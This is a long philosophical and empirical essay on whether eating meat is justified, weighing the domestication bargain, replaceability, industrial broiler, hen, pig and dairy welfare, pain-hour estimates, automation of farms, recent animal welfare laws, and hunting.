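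The philosopher Nick Zangwill (2021) goes further in *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat*, arguing that people have a duty to eat such animals. He thinks the duty comes from a long history of mutual benefit, much as adults owe something to the parents who raised them. Other duties can outweigh it, and it does not extend to animals whose lives are miserable. He estimates that at least about 5 per cent of meat comes from animals that live well, and gives New Zealand's sheep as an example.

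The first two premises are reasonable for the free-range farm. If people stopped eating pigs, there would be far fewer of them, though they would not die out, since they do well in the wild in many countries. It is harder to show that the benefit justifies the killing.

### Consent, exit and the terms

Pigs never agreed to a bargain with people. When Budiansky says that animals chose domestication, he means that those that tolerated people tended to leave more descendants. House mice prospered in the same way, and nobody thinks they agreed to be trapped in exchange for food.

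People sometimes make agreements on behalf of those who cannot consent. For a child who needs an operation, they ask what would be in the child's interest. A guardian acting for a young pig would accept feed and shelter but not slaughter, unless refusing slaughter would lead to something worse for the pig. Refusing would not prevent the pig from existing, because it already exists.

Zangwill imagines an animal that gains the ability to reason and speak for an hour, and protests against being killed. He would answer that it is a selfish free rider, like someone who dodges taxes, because it has benefited from a practice that gives many animals good lives and would collapse if none were slaughtered. But taxpayers lose only some money and go on using the services they support, whereas the animal loses its life. The farmer could also spare this one animal and carry on farming.

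More basically, only moral agents can owe anything, so a pig that cannot understand an agreement cannot owe its life under it. Under the bargain argument, the pig is enough of an agent to owe its life but has no say in the terms. Zangwill does not think the pig has to have agreed to anything. He says that killing it is a matter of justice and compares this with punishing a criminal, but a criminal has done something to deserve punishment.

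A fair agreement also usually lets both sides leave. Farmers can quit, but fences keep pigs in, and modern meat chickens would not survive long if released. The Tozhu reindeer come closest to being able to leave, since they wander off for days and return of their own accord. Their return is good evidence that they like salt, but not that they accept slaughter, which they don't know about.

The free-range farmer keeps her side of the bargain much better than an industrial producer does. A lame broiler in a crowded shed gets food but hardly a good life, so anyone who relies on the bargain must reject most present-day chicken farming. But even the free-range farmer may fail at the end. Her animals typically go to the same slaughterhouses as industrially farmed ones, and the journey and the killing can be painful and stressful. If she buys laying hens, they probably come from a hatchery that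 kills most of the male chicks soon after they hatch, when they have had only about a day of life in return.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests testing the argument on humans, with an imaginary farm that creates people, gives them twenty happy years and then kills them for their organs. By the same reasoning, the farm has benefited these people, because they would never have existed without the plan to take their organs, and they should now do their part. Yet almost everyone would call the killing murder.

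Zangwill replies that no group of humans owes its existence to such a practice, and that humans have special rights because they can reason. The American philosopher Loren Lomasky also appeals to human rights. Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence*, doubts that this is enough. If being alive is such a great benefit, it is not obvious why a right should outweigh it, especially when the people on the organ farm would have been unable to reason and had no rights without it. If the right does outweigh it, the farmer's justification for killing her pig is that pigs have no right to life, which she would still need to show, and the bargain is unnecessary.

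### The logic of the larder

In 1896 the English writer Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. Henry Salt's *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896) imagines the pig's answer. The pig tells the philosopher that nobody consulted it about being born and that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for its life. It also suspects that he decided to eat pork first and then looked for a moral reason.

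The American legal scholar Gary Francione, who campaigns to abolish all use of animals, made a similar complaint about Zangwill on his website, Abolitionist Approach (2022). He thinks animal ethics is the best example of how wanting to eat something can make intelligent people reason badly. He may be right, but a self-interested person can still give a good argument.

Salt's better-known reply is his essay "Logic of the Larder", in *The Humanities of Diet, Some Reasonings and Rhymings* (Salt, 1914). He argued that it is a mistake to compare existing with not existing. Someone who is alive can be glad to be alive, but before they existed there was no one who would have been worse off if they had never come into existence. In *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, he reminded Dean Inge, a clergyman, that the Roman poet Lucretius had already exposed the same error.

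Salt is right that a farmer who decides not to breed a pig deprives nobody. But the claim that existence can never be good or bad for anyone is hard to defend, because it implies that breeding an animal that will feel only agony isn't bad for the animal. McMahan and the British philosopher Derek Parfit therefore say that a life can be good for the one who lives it without being better for them than never existing. A pig on the free-range farm may well have benefited in this sense.

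Podgorski grants this benefit but argues that it does not excuse the killing. He imagines a culture in which parents love their first two children and have more only because they enjoy abusing them. The later children are glad to be alive and would not exist without the custom. Each beating is still wrong, because by then the child exists and would be better off without it. Podgorski credits the philosopher Ben Bramble with the underlying point that each part of a practice needs its own justification. Breeding the pig may have been good for it, but killing it is a separate act, and the farmer could let it live instead.

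The farmer may answer that breeding pigs and selling them for meat aren't really separate acts, because she can afford to breed them only if she sells them. She is right about the money, and that explains why she won't keep them all. But parents who could afford a third child only by selling it at the age of ten would have no right to sell it, though they would have a good reason not to have it.

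The Oxford philosopher Adrian Kreutz, replying to Zangwill, notes that moral philosophers often appeal to future lives, as when they argue that people should cut carbon emissions for the sake of their great-grandchildren. But this is a duty to avoid harming whoever will be alive, and it does not require anyone to have more great-grandchildren. Similarly, a duty to treat future pigs well does not require a farmer to breed any.

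### Replacing one flock with another

A utilitarian can instead defend farming by appealing to replaceability, without claiming that the animal has agreed to or owes anything. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has defended eating meat this way, arguing that each new flock restores the welfare lost when the previous one was killed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary week on the free-range farm is worth one unit of welfare to a chicken, and that a chicken left alone would live five years, or 260 weeks. The farmer has room for 100 birds. If she kills each flock at thirteen weeks and replaces it the same day, she raises twenty flocks in those five years.

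| What the farmer does | Birds | Total welfare over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lets one flock of 100 live out its life | 100 | 100 × 260 × 1 = 26,000 |
| Raises twenty flocks of 100 and kills them painlessly | 2,000 | 2,000 × 13 × 1 = 26,000 |
| Does the same, but slaughter costs each bird half a unit | 2,000 | 26,000 − 1,000 = 25,000 |
| Raises twenty crowded flocks of 200, at 0.6 units a week | 4,000 | 4,000 × 13 × 0.6 = 31,200 |

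If killing is painless, the twenty flocks together have exactly as much welfare as the single flock that lives for five years. Distress at slaughter makes replacement slightly worse, though old age might also make the long-lived birds' last year less pleasant. Either difference is small compared with the 25,000 units of chicken welfare that would not exist if the farmer grew cabbages instead. A utilitarian would also have to count the effects on the people who eat the food and the wild animals that might live on the land.

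The last row is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to defend free-range farming. Doubling the number of birds makes each bird's life much worse but raises total welfare. Someone who cares only about total welfare should therefore prefer the crowded farm, as long as the lives there are worth living.

Replaceability also seems to apply to people. If someone painlessly killed a happy man and replaced him with an equally happy baby, total happiness might not fall. Utilitarians usually answer that such killings, unlike those of chickens, would terrify everyone else and leave relatives grieving. But this answer does not apply to an organ farm that keeps its plans secret from residents who have no relatives.

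Singer restricts replaceability to beings that have no conception of themselves as existing over time and no preferences about their own future. This protects nearly all adult humans, and perhaps pigs, depending on how far ahead they think, but it does not protect newborn babies for their own sake. Singer accepts this, and thinks killing a healthy newborn is wrong largely because of what it does to the parents. Those who find this unacceptable need something like the deprivation view, on which a chicken that dies at thirteen weeks loses the 247 weeks it could have lived, and the next chicken's happiness does not make up for that loss.

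### What a keeper owes

The philosopher Clare Palmer thinks that people who deliberately create sentient animals unable to meet their own needs take on special obligations to them. Her view extends the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument that people have responsibilities to those who are especially vulnerable to their choices. On her view, a farmer has to feed her pigs because she had them bred and fenced in, whereas nobody has to feed wild boar in a hard winter.

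This undermines the bargain, which treats food, shelter and protection as things the farmer gives in exchange for the pig's life, when she already owed the pig those things. A father cannot claim his grown-up son's kidney in return for eighteen years of meals. The farmer owes this care even though others bred pigs to be dependent over thousands of years, because she chose to bring these pigs into the world knowing what they would need. Whether her duty of care also forbids killing them depends on how much a pig loses by dying, since a duty to look after an animal can sometimes permit or even require a painless death.

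Some philosophers instead accuse the farmer of betraying her pigs. She uses her knowledge of what they like and fear to win their trust. They come when she rattles a bucket, and on their last morning they follow the same bucket into a lorry. Industry has studied how to gain and use such trust. Researchers have tested whether stroking beef cattle makes them easier to move through a slaughterhouse, since calm cattle are safer to handle and stress makes their meat tougher.

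The New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier observed that people feel disappointed when something they merely rely on fails them, but betrayed when someone they trust does. An animal might merely rely on its keeper, as people rely on a bus. But Baier also thought that infants trust their parents long before they can judge anyone's character, and a pig's ease with a familiar person seems closer to an infant's trust than to reliance on a bus. Those who make the charge of betrayal add that it doesn't depend on the pig's understanding. They argue that a person who wins an innocent creature's trust in order to exploit it shows bad character, even if the creature never finds out.

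The charge of betrayal applies more clearly to the kind farmer than to the manager of a shed whose chickens flee from him, because the chickens have no trust to betray. That is no reason for her to frighten her pigs, since gentle handling spares them fear, which is good for them whatever happens later. Winning an animal's trust and then killing it is not always a betrayal. A vet who calms a dying dog before putting it down does not betray it, because she is acting for the dog's sake. The farmer betrays her pigs if death is a real loss to them and she has used their trust to bring it about for her own benefit. Serpell expects that herders who live closely with their animals may find killing them even harder to bear than hunters do, and Stépanoff and colleagues report that Eveny herders apologise to a reindeer between the two knife blows that kill it.

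### Ending domestication or sharing a society

If domestication is not a fair bargain, farmers still have to decide what to do about animals that cannot live without them. Francione would care for those that already exist and breed no more. He objects to domestication itself, because the animals depend on people for everything all their lives, however kind their owners are. He extends this even to pets, and has said that he would not breed the last two dogs in the world.

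Savid (2024), in *The Ethics of Ideal Animal Farming*, reaches a related conclusion about farms that cause no suffering. Such farms still use animals as resources without their consent, which she thinks is always wrong. Zangwill predicts that if most people stopped eating meat, it would be the worst disaster for animals since the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs. But breeds can disappear without anyone killing or hurting an animal, if farmers let the last generation grow old. The stronger objection to Francione is that preventing every pig from breeding also interferes with pigs, and may deprive them of things they enjoy, such as raising young.

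In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that Francione draws the wrong lesson from the injustice of domestication. Slavers brought Africans to America by force, and the remedy was to make their descendants equal members of society, not to stop them from having descendants. Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that domesticated animals should likewise be citizens where they live, with a right to stay, to receive medical care and to have their interests count in public decisions. Like some people with severe cognitive disabilities, they could not vote but could take part through companions who know them well and can tell what they want. Political decisions would then depend partly on people's ability to read animals, so misreading them would have more serious consequences.

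Citizenship rules out slaughter but not every use. Citizens ask things of one another, and a sheep with a heavy fleece needs shearing anyway. Donaldson and Kymlicka would allow people to use wool and perhaps eggs, as long as the animals' own interests come first. On these terms the farmer could keep chickens and sell their eggs, but not kill the birds when they stopped laying. If a hen lays well for three years and lives for eight, and the farmer also keeps a cockerel for every hen because half the chicks are male, three years of eggs have to pay for sixteen years of feed. Few customers would pay that much, so most farmed animals would disappear under this proposal too.

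## What industrial farming does to the animals in it

Few farmed animals live like the free-range farmer's pigs and chickens. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, people killed more than 80 billion land animals for meat in 2022, including about 75 billion chickens, 1.5 billion pigs and 300 million cattle. The number of farmed fish is less certain because governments record them by weight. In a 2023 article in *Animal Welfare*, Alison Mood and colleagues divided those weights by the typical weight of a fish at slaughter, and estimated that farmers killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019.

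The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about 74 per cent of farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish live on factory farms. In the United States, it estimates that 99 per cent of farmed land animals do. These figures are rough, partly because they are based on farm size, and large farms are not always cruel. About nine in ten of the land animals that people kill for meat are chickens, so judging industrial farming largely means judging how farmers treat chickens.

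Hardly anyone disputes the fifth premise's claim that industrial farming makes animals suffer. The amount of suffering still matters to the fourth premise, that taste, price and custom do not justify it, because cheaper food might justify mild discomfort.

### Where the suffering comes from

Most of the harm comes from breeding animals to produce more and from spending less on each one. In a Canadian experiment that Martin Zuidhof and colleagues published in 2014, chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 ate the same feed. At eight weeks they weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms on average, so breeding alone had more than quadrupled their growth. A bird that grows this fast costs less to feed and leaves the shed sooner, but its legs and heart have to support a much heavier body. When Toby Knowles and colleagues scored the walking of 51,000 British broilers at about 40 days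 old, over 27 per cent walked poorly and 3 per cent could hardly walk. The experiments with painkillers suggest that many such birds are in pain, though perhaps not all.

Fast growth also harms the birds' parents. They carry the same genes and would become too heavy to breed if they ate as much as they liked, so farmers feed them much less, which leaves them hungry for much of their lives.

European Union rules allow up to 42 kilograms of broiler chicken per square metre, which is about seventeen birds of 2.5 kilograms. Droppings build up in the litter, and the ammonia from them can burn the birds' feet and breasts. Crowding can make every bird in the shed worse off and may slow its growth a little, but the farmer can still earn more because the cost of the building and heating is spread over more birds.

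A modern laying hen produces about 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, lays roughly a dozen. Some of the calcium for the shells comes from her bones, which is one reason so many hens break their keel bones. In a conventional American cage she has about 430 square centimetres of space, or two-thirds of a sheet of A4 paper, and cannot nest, perch or bathe in dust. Hens that have little to do and cannot get away from each other may peck one another's feathers and flesh, so hatcheries remove part of the beak, which contains nerves. Male chicks of laying breeds will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Hatcheries kill about seven billion of them a year, usually by grinding or gassing them within a day of hatching.

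On many pig farms, a pregnant sow spends most of her nearly four months of pregnancy in a crate about 60 centimetres wide and two metres long, in which she can stand up and lie down but cannot turn round. Farmers defend the crate because it stops sows that do not know each other from fighting over food, and because it lets a worker feed and check each sow separately. Larger pens with straw and feeding stalls also reduce fighting, but they cost more. Farmers also cut off piglets' tails, because pigs in bare, crowded pens bite each other's tails. Pigs that have straw to root in do this less. European Union rules therefore forbid routine tail docking, but farmers in most member states still dock most of their pigs. Docking protects a pig from a worse injury, but the pig would seldom need this protection if the farmer gave it more space and something to do.

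Many farmers castrate male piglets, often without pain relief, because the meat of some uncastrated boars smells unpleasant when cooked.

A dairy cow gives milk only after she has calved, so farmers have her inseminated about once a year and usually take the calf away within hours or days. The average American cow now produces about eleven tonnes of milk a year, more than four times as much as in 1950. High yields strain her metabolism, and concrete floors are hard on her feet. A 2023 review by Peter Thomsen and colleagues found that on average about 23 per cent of dairy cows were lame. A cow can live to about twenty, but many farmers send her to slaughter at five or six because she has gone lame, failed to conceive or begun to produce less milk.

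Before slaughter, workers catch the broilers, often carrying several in each hand by the legs, and pack them into crates for the lorry. In many slaughterhouses, workers hang the birds upside down from metal shackles, which hurts most if their legs are already sore. The line then drags the birds' heads through electrified water to stun them. A bird that raises its head can miss the current and reach the knife conscious, and if the knife also misses, the bird may enter the scalding tank alive. Slaughterhouses often stun pigs with carbon dioxide, though pigs are averse to it. Many farmed fish suffocate in air or on ice.

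### Counting hours of pain

The biologists Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso founded the Welfare Footprint Project to estimate how long an average animal spends in pain of each intensity, because a list of injuries isn't enough to judge how bad a bird's life is or which reform would help it most. They use four levels of pain. An animal can ignore annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain interferes with what the animal is doing but doesn't stop it from eating or moving about. Disabling pain takes up most of its attention and prevents it from enjoying anything. Excruciating pain is unbearable even for a moment, as when a bird enters the scalding tank alive.

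For each problem, such as lameness, the researchers estimate how many animals have it and how long each stage lasts. They then divide their confidence among the four levels of pain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of the birds in a flock become lame for 120 waking hours, and the researchers judge from the evidence that there is a 20 per cent chance the pain is annoying, a 50 per cent chance it is hurtful and a 30 per cent chance it is disabling. The average bird then has 0.25 × 120 × 0.3 = 9 hours of disabling pain, along with 15 hours of hurtful pain and 6 of annoying pain. The researchers add up the results for all the problems to get the total for an average life.

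The project used this method to compare conventional broilers, which reach 2.5 kilograms in about six weeks, with slower-growing ones, which take about eight. The slower-growing birds are raised under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards that campaigners ask food companies to adopt. The table shows the estimated differences and their ranges. The project estimates that switching to the slower-growing birds prevents 24 per cent of hurtful pain, 66 per cent of disabling pain and 78 per cent of excruciating pain, and the totals for each kind of bird follow from these percentages.

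| Pain per bird | Conventional | Slower-growing | Pain prevented | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful | 329 hours | 250 hours | 79 hours | -99 to 260 hours |
| Disabling | 50 hours | 17 hours | 33 hours | 13 to 53 hours |
| Excruciating | 32 seconds | 7 seconds | 25 seconds | 5 to 45 seconds |

On these estimates, a conventional broiler spends about 380 of the roughly 1,000 hours of its life in pain that is hurtful or worse. The slower-growing bird lives two weeks longer, which gives it more time to be in pain, and the estimated range includes the possibility that it could spend 99 more hours in hurtful pain than the conventional bird. Across the whole estimated range for disabling pain, however, the slower-growing bird spends less time in it.

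Much of this rests on judgment. Researchers can count lame birds and time how long they are lame, but they have to infer from behaviour, injuries and responses to painkillers whether the pain is hurtful or disabling. If the chance of disabling pain in the invented example were 15 per cent instead of 30, the nine hours would fall to four and a half. The conflicting experiments on whether lame birds choose feed containing a painkiller bear directly on such numbers. Adding up the hours of pain from each problem may also count an hour twice if a bird is lame and overheated at the same time. The method leaves out pleasure and does not determine how many hours of annoying pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain.

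The comparison between the two kinds of bird is more reliable than either total, because the same judgments apply to both. If the researchers rated lameness as twice as painful as it is, they did so for both birds, and the faster-growing one still fares worse as long as it is lame for longer. A critic who thinks that chickens feel little pain can therefore accept the ranking without accepting the figure of 50 hours.

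The same group applied the method to fish in a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*. They estimated that a rainbow trout suffocating in air has about ten minutes of moderate to extreme pain, with a range of two to twenty-two minutes. They calculated that electrical stunning equipment could prevent between 60 and 1,200 minutes of such pain for each dollar invested. These figures assume that trout feel pain, which is less certain than it is for chickens.

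### Who notices a particular animal

One large American broiler farm can have four sheds with 25,000 birds in each. If one person walks through them for four hours a day, each bird gets about a seventh of a second. The farmer is looking for dead birds and for signs that something is wrong with the whole shed, and has no time to work out whether one bird is sitting because she's tired or because her leg hurts. *A Step Too Far?* (Travers, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that poultry farmers still manage welfare by the flock, which makes it difficult to look after individual birds, and that dairy farmers tend to be much closer to their cows.

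A farmer who accepts that every chicken can feel pain may still plan for a certain percentage to die, because treating one bird costs more than the bird is worth. Someone who owned three hens would notice that one was limping and have to decide what to do about it. On a large farm, people who may never see the birds decide in advance how many will go lame, when a breeding company chooses its parent stock or a buyer agrees a price.

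Slaughterhouses divide the work among many people. The American political scientist Timothy Pachirat took a job in a Nebraska cattle slaughterhouse and described it in *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011), named after how often an animal died there. He counted 121 different jobs on the killing floor. Workers told him that only the "knocker", who fires a steel bolt into the animal's head, did the killing. Workers in the other 120 jobs could hang, cut and wash carcasses all day without thinking of themselves as killers, although nobody would have fired the bolt without them. A Yukaghir hunter who feels that he has killed a person cannot attribute the killing to a coworker in this way.

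Robots could replace everyone involved in the process. Travers and colleagues asked 67 Australians about this in twelve discussion groups in 2023, and another 23 in two "community juries" in 2025. The discussion groups considered invented scenarios, one of them about poultry. The jurors watched experts give presentations, questioned them, and then debated whether fully automatic farms would be acceptable.

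Most participants wanted people to keep supervising the animals. One asked who would guarantee humane treatment when a robot "isn't accountable for anything". When a facilitator suggested that chickens might not care whether a human or a robot looked after them, a juror replied that people might care, and that somebody has to take responsibility. Some jurors thought this responsibility continued in the slaughterhouse, where people should keep feeling uncomfortable about killing. Participants also thought that farmers develop an intuitive sense of how an animal is feeling, and that a machine could not reproduce it.

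Others disagreed. A participant who had worked on farms said that people shake and kick chickens that peck them, and that a robot would not lose its temper. Another imagined chickens living almost like wild birds, with machines bringing their food and hardly any people around. A few said they were not really concerned about farm animals unless the treatment was extremely bad. One farm worker admitted that it was harder to feel empathy with chickens than with mammals.

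Travers and colleagues conclude that the Australian public would probably reject farms without people, but might accept robots under human supervision. Ninety jurors are too few to establish this, and the researchers list other reasons for caution. They had not designed the project to study relations between people and animals, they did not record who had experience of livestock, many jurors already had an interest in farming, and some confused robots with artificial intelligence in general. The jurors' reasons are more useful. They valued the attention of a person who knows the animals, but a broiler in a shed of 25,000 gets very little of it now. A camera system might detect that bird's limp sooner than any worker could, but this would help the bird only if somebody were willing to pay for its treatment.

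Automatic milking on dairy farms lets each cow choose when to be milked and gives farmers more free time. But Travers and colleagues report concerns that farmers who learn about their cows mainly from data may come to think of them as objects. Cows that rarely meet people also panic more easily when somebody has to handle them.

### Lives worth living

Defenders of industrial farming can admit that animals suffer in it and still think that many of them have lives worth living. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), written with Lusk, Norwood judged that beef cattle, which in the United States usually spend most of their lives on pasture, have such lives, and that dairy cows and broilers probably do too. He did not think so of caged hens or of pigs on typical industrial farms.

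These are one economist's judgments, and other people who know farms well disagree with them, especially about broilers. The Welfare Footprint estimates can't settle the disagreement, because they leave out the hours in which a broiler is comfortable. But Norwood's list makes it hard to defend the whole industry, since even a sympathetic observer judged that some of its main products come from animals that would have been better off not living.

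Even if he is right about broilers, a farmer who crowds them still owes them a reason, because the same birds could have had more space. As Podgorski argued about killing, a benefit at the start of an animal's life doesn't excuse every later harm to it.

Fast growth is harder to criticise in this way. A bird of a fast-growing breed could not have been a bird of a slower one, just as a person could not have had different parents. If its life is worth living, the breeder has not made it worse off by breeding it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit, who made it famous, thought there could still be a reason against such choices. If a couple can have either a child who will always be in pain or, by waiting a month, a different child who will not, most people think they have a reason to wait, even though waiting does nothing for the first child. A breeder who can produce a chicken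 with sound legs has a similar reason not to produce a lame one. But this is a reason to reduce the suffering in the world, and someone who believes that an act can be wrong only if it makes some individual worse off will not accept it.

### Cheap food

The low price of meat is a better defence of industrial farming. People in the United States eat about 45 kilograms of chicken each a year, which is roughly 25 birds. If slower-growing chicken costs a dollar more per kilogram because the birds eat for two more weeks, someone who switched would pay 45 dollars more a year and, on the Welfare Footprint estimates, spare chickens about 825 hours of disabling pain. Most Americans could afford this, or could eat less chicken and spend the same. For a poor family of four, the extra 180 dollars a year would be a real loss, and a defender is right to count it.

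It is less clear that poor people in rich countries need industrial meat. Marco Springmann and colleagues compared the cost of diets in 150 countries in a 2021 article in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. In richer countries, healthy diets with little or no meat cost up to about a third less than what people ate at the time. In poorer countries, they cost at least 18 to 29 per cent more, because many people there live mainly on cheap grains and starchy roots. Milk and eggs can also supply nutrients that small children in poor countries often lack. The comparison included the price of ingredients but not cooking time, which matters to someone who works two jobs.

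Because the fourth premise has a condition about alternatives, it holds for most people in rich countries but fails for many in poor ones. A government could also help its poorest citizens to buy food without lowering the price by harming animals. Parents who cannot afford school shoes have a claim to help, but this does not entitle a factory to make the shoes more cheaply by mistreating its workers. The comparison works only if animals have a claim of their own not to suffer, which Hsiao and Carruthers deny.

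### Shelter and reform

Sheds protect animals from foxes, cold and storms, and from diseases that wild birds carry, including avian influenza. This is a good reason to house chickens, but it doesn't justify keeping seventeen of them per square metre, and crowding helps disease spread once it gets in.

In 2021, Schuck-Paim and colleagues examined records from over 6,000 flocks in sixteen countries and found no difference in recent years between hens' death rates in cages and in indoor cage-free systems. Egg producers used to argue that hens die more often outside cages, where they can attack each other in large groups. Deaths in cage-free systems had fallen as farmers gained experience with them, so the higher early death rates were partly due to inexperience. Schuck-Paim has campaigned on the basis of such findings, but the records came from commercial farms.

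The European Union banned bare cages for hens from 2012. Germany stopped hatcheries from killing male chicks in 2022, and some now use machines that identify the sex of an embryo in the egg, which adds perhaps a cent or two to the price of each egg. Such reforms suggest that someone can defend large farms without defending everything they do. If a large farm kept healthy, slow-growing birds with enough space and killed them without pain, it would no longer cause the suffering that the fifth premise describes, and the argument would not apply to it. Its meat would also be more expensive. The defence from reform therefore conflicts with the defence from cheap food, since most of the suffering exists because removing it costs money.

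Producers who spend that money also face competition from those who don't, so reformers want laws as well as promises. According to the ASPCA, an animal protection charity, a provision in the US House of Representatives' farm bill would undo state laws that protect farm animals and prevent states from passing new ones. The ASPCA argues that this would hurt farmers who have already invested in better housing.

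### Laws that recognise sentience

Many governments now accept that farm animals can suffer. The British Parliament did so in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which covers all vertebrates other than humans, along with octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The Act set up an expert committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers must answer its reports in Parliament, but the Act gives farmers no new duties.

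Other laws bind farmers, including the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering and forbids mutilation. Regulations under the Act allow exceptions in England, including docking piglets' tails, trimming hens' beaks and disbudding calves, subject to conditions. Courts deciding whether suffering was unnecessary must consider whether the person had a legitimate purpose and acted as a reasonably competent and humane person would, which protects a farmer who does what other competent farmers do.

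On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals asked British ministers to make these laws consistent. Veit (2026), who signed their open letter, reproduces it in *Breaking News*. Octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters all come under the Sentience Act but not the Animal Welfare Act. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses and squid but not crabs or lobsters, which do come under the rules on slaughter. The government's own Animal Sentience Committee had pointed out these inconsistencies in January. The signatories also want a regular process for deciding when evidence of sentience is strong enough to add a group of animals to the Act. They are particularly concerned with insects, since farmers now raise them for food and animal feed.

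Both requests are reasonable, and a clear process would implement much of what Birch proposes for uncertain cases. But neither would do much for broiler chickens, because all the main British laws already cover chickens and still permit the practices that hurt them.

Mexico has gone further in legislation. Its lower house passed the country's first national animal welfare law on 18 November 2026 with 470 votes in favour, according to *Diputados aprueban Ley de Bienestar Animal por unanimidad* (Izquierdo, 2026). The Senate had passed it by 115 votes to 1 in September, and *Avala pleno del Senado la Ley de Bienestar Animal* (Robles de la Rosa, 2026) reported that it prohibits mistreatment and overcrowding during transport. On 19 November the law still needed the president's signature, according to *Mexico’s New Animal Welfare Law Adds Offender Registry* (Gringo Gazette, 2026).

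Almomento's *México aprueba histórica ley de bienestar animal* (2026) reports that Mexico's new animal welfare law recognises animals as sentient, sets national standards for their care and allows fines of up to about 234,000 pesos. The law puts into effect a December 2024 constitutional reform that prohibited mistreating animals. It does not ban bullfights or cockfights, which the states will continue to regulate, even though it recognises that animals can suffer and recent polls suggest that more than 70 per cent of Mexicans oppose bullfighting.

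Mexico's new animal protection law also covers animals raised for food, according to *Good News! Mexico's Congress Passes Sweeping Animal Protection Bill* (Davis, 2026), an article for the campaign group Lady Freethinker. The version that a lower-house committee approved on 17 November prohibits mutilations, according to *Avanza en Diputados Ley General de Protección Animal* (Castellanos, 2026). Pigs would gain a great deal if that applied to tail docking on farms, but very little if it applied only to pets. Much of the law's effect on farmed animals will also depend on how officials reconcile it with the *Ley Federal de Sanidad Animal* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2007), the animal health law that already provides for rules on livestock farming and slaughterhouses.

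The exemptions are more explicit in the United States, where most states exclude customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. Farmers are safer from prosecution for a practice as more of them adopt it, so the industry largely decides what counts as cruelty to its own animals. Gustin (2026), in *New Paper Challenges Cruelty Exemptions for Food-Producing Animals*, reports on a lawyer's argument that could allow prosecutors to pursue cruelty that the law has treated as accepted practice. Courts may reject the argument, and if a court accepted it, legislatures could write clearer exemptions.

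US federal law gives farmed animals little protection. The Animal Welfare Act does not cover animals raised for food, and the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act does not cover poultry. More than nine in ten of the land animals killed in American slaughterhouses are chickens, so the slaughter act covers fewer than one in ten. In its proposals for the 2026 farm bill, the ASPCA (2026) asks Congress to remove the poultry exemption and to limit how long animals travel without rest.

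The Trump administration has meanwhile made animal welfare one of its causes. In February 2026 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) announced a campaign against dog fighting and dog breeders who repeatedly break welfare rules. In September the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, promised new standards, training and staff to protect companion animals, saying that "animals deserve to be treated with respect and cared for properly" (WTAQ, *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare*, 2026). But the administration's agenda leaves out almost all of the ten billion land animals that Americans farm for food each year (Scott-Reid, *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals*, October 2026). Rollins's principle would also cover pigs, which are at least as likely as dogs to feel pain. The difference in treatment may reflect the fact that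 many voters live with dogs and very few live with pigs.

Canada kills hundreds of millions of farmed animals a year but has no laws that set enforceable welfare standards on farms, according to a report by four animal advocacy groups that Cant (2026) summarises in *Canada’s Farmed Animal Laws Leave Hundreds Of Millions Behind*. The groups are campaigning for such laws, so they have an interest in describing the present ones as weak. A national council of farmers, veterinarians, scientists and welfare groups writes detailed codes of practice for each species, but in most of the country farmers are not legally required to follow them.

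## How hunting compares with industrial farming

A wild deer finds its own food and shelter until a hunter shoots it, so some people who refuse to buy factory-farmed chicken eat venison with a clear conscience. Whether they should depends partly on how well hunters shoot and partly on why they hunt.

### Why people hunt

Subsistence hunters live largely on what they kill. The argument against industrial farming applies only to people with good alternatives, so a similar argument against hunting would not apply to a family that would otherwise go hungry. Such a family still has a reason to hunt carefully, because a wounded caribou that escapes suffers and feeds nobody.

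Most hunters in rich countries could buy beans instead of eating meat. Those who hunt for meat are in much the same position as people who buy chicken, so they need to show that hunting does less harm than industrial farming.

Others hunt to control animal numbers. Britain has had no wolves for centuries, and its deer eat crops and young trees and cause road accidents. Abbate holds in *Veganism, (Almost) Harm-Free Animal Flesh, and Nonmaleficence* that a harm is morally necessary only if it serves an end important enough to justify it and people cannot achieve that end without it. A cull meets this standard if deer are doing serious damage and fences or other measures won't stop them. The standard is harder to meet where hunters help create the problem. According to *Has an Ugly Caw* (Aarnio and Aaltola, 2023), hunters in Finland commonly feed white-tailed deer through the winter, which keeps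 them plentiful, and the deer then damage the surrounding land.

A trophy hunter wants the animal's head, horns or skin, though other people may eat the meat. Defenders point out that hunting fees can pay for guards and give landowners a reason to keep land wild. If the money protects animals, that may justify a government's decision to sell permits, but the hunter could give the same money without shooting anything. Trophy hunters prefer large males, and when they kill a male lion, the males that take over his pride often kill his cubs.

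### A deer and a broiler

The table compares a deer shot for meat with a broiler chicken, because most land animals farmed for meat are chickens.

| | Wild deer | Broiler |
|---|---|---|
| Life before death | Free to roam and forage, but exposed to hunger, cold and parasites | Has food and shelter, but often goes lame |
| Confinement | None | Its whole life, about 47 days |
| Manner of death | Usually a bullet, and death within two minutes | Catching, transport, shackling, stunning and the knife |
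| Death it would otherwise have had | Starvation, disease, a car, a predator or a later bullet | None, because nobody would have bred it |
| Deaths for 36 kg of meat | 1 | About 16 |
| Effect on other animals | May orphan young or disturb the herd, but leaves more food | Little, since the farmer replaces the whole flock |
| Killer's attention | On one animal at a time | On thousands |

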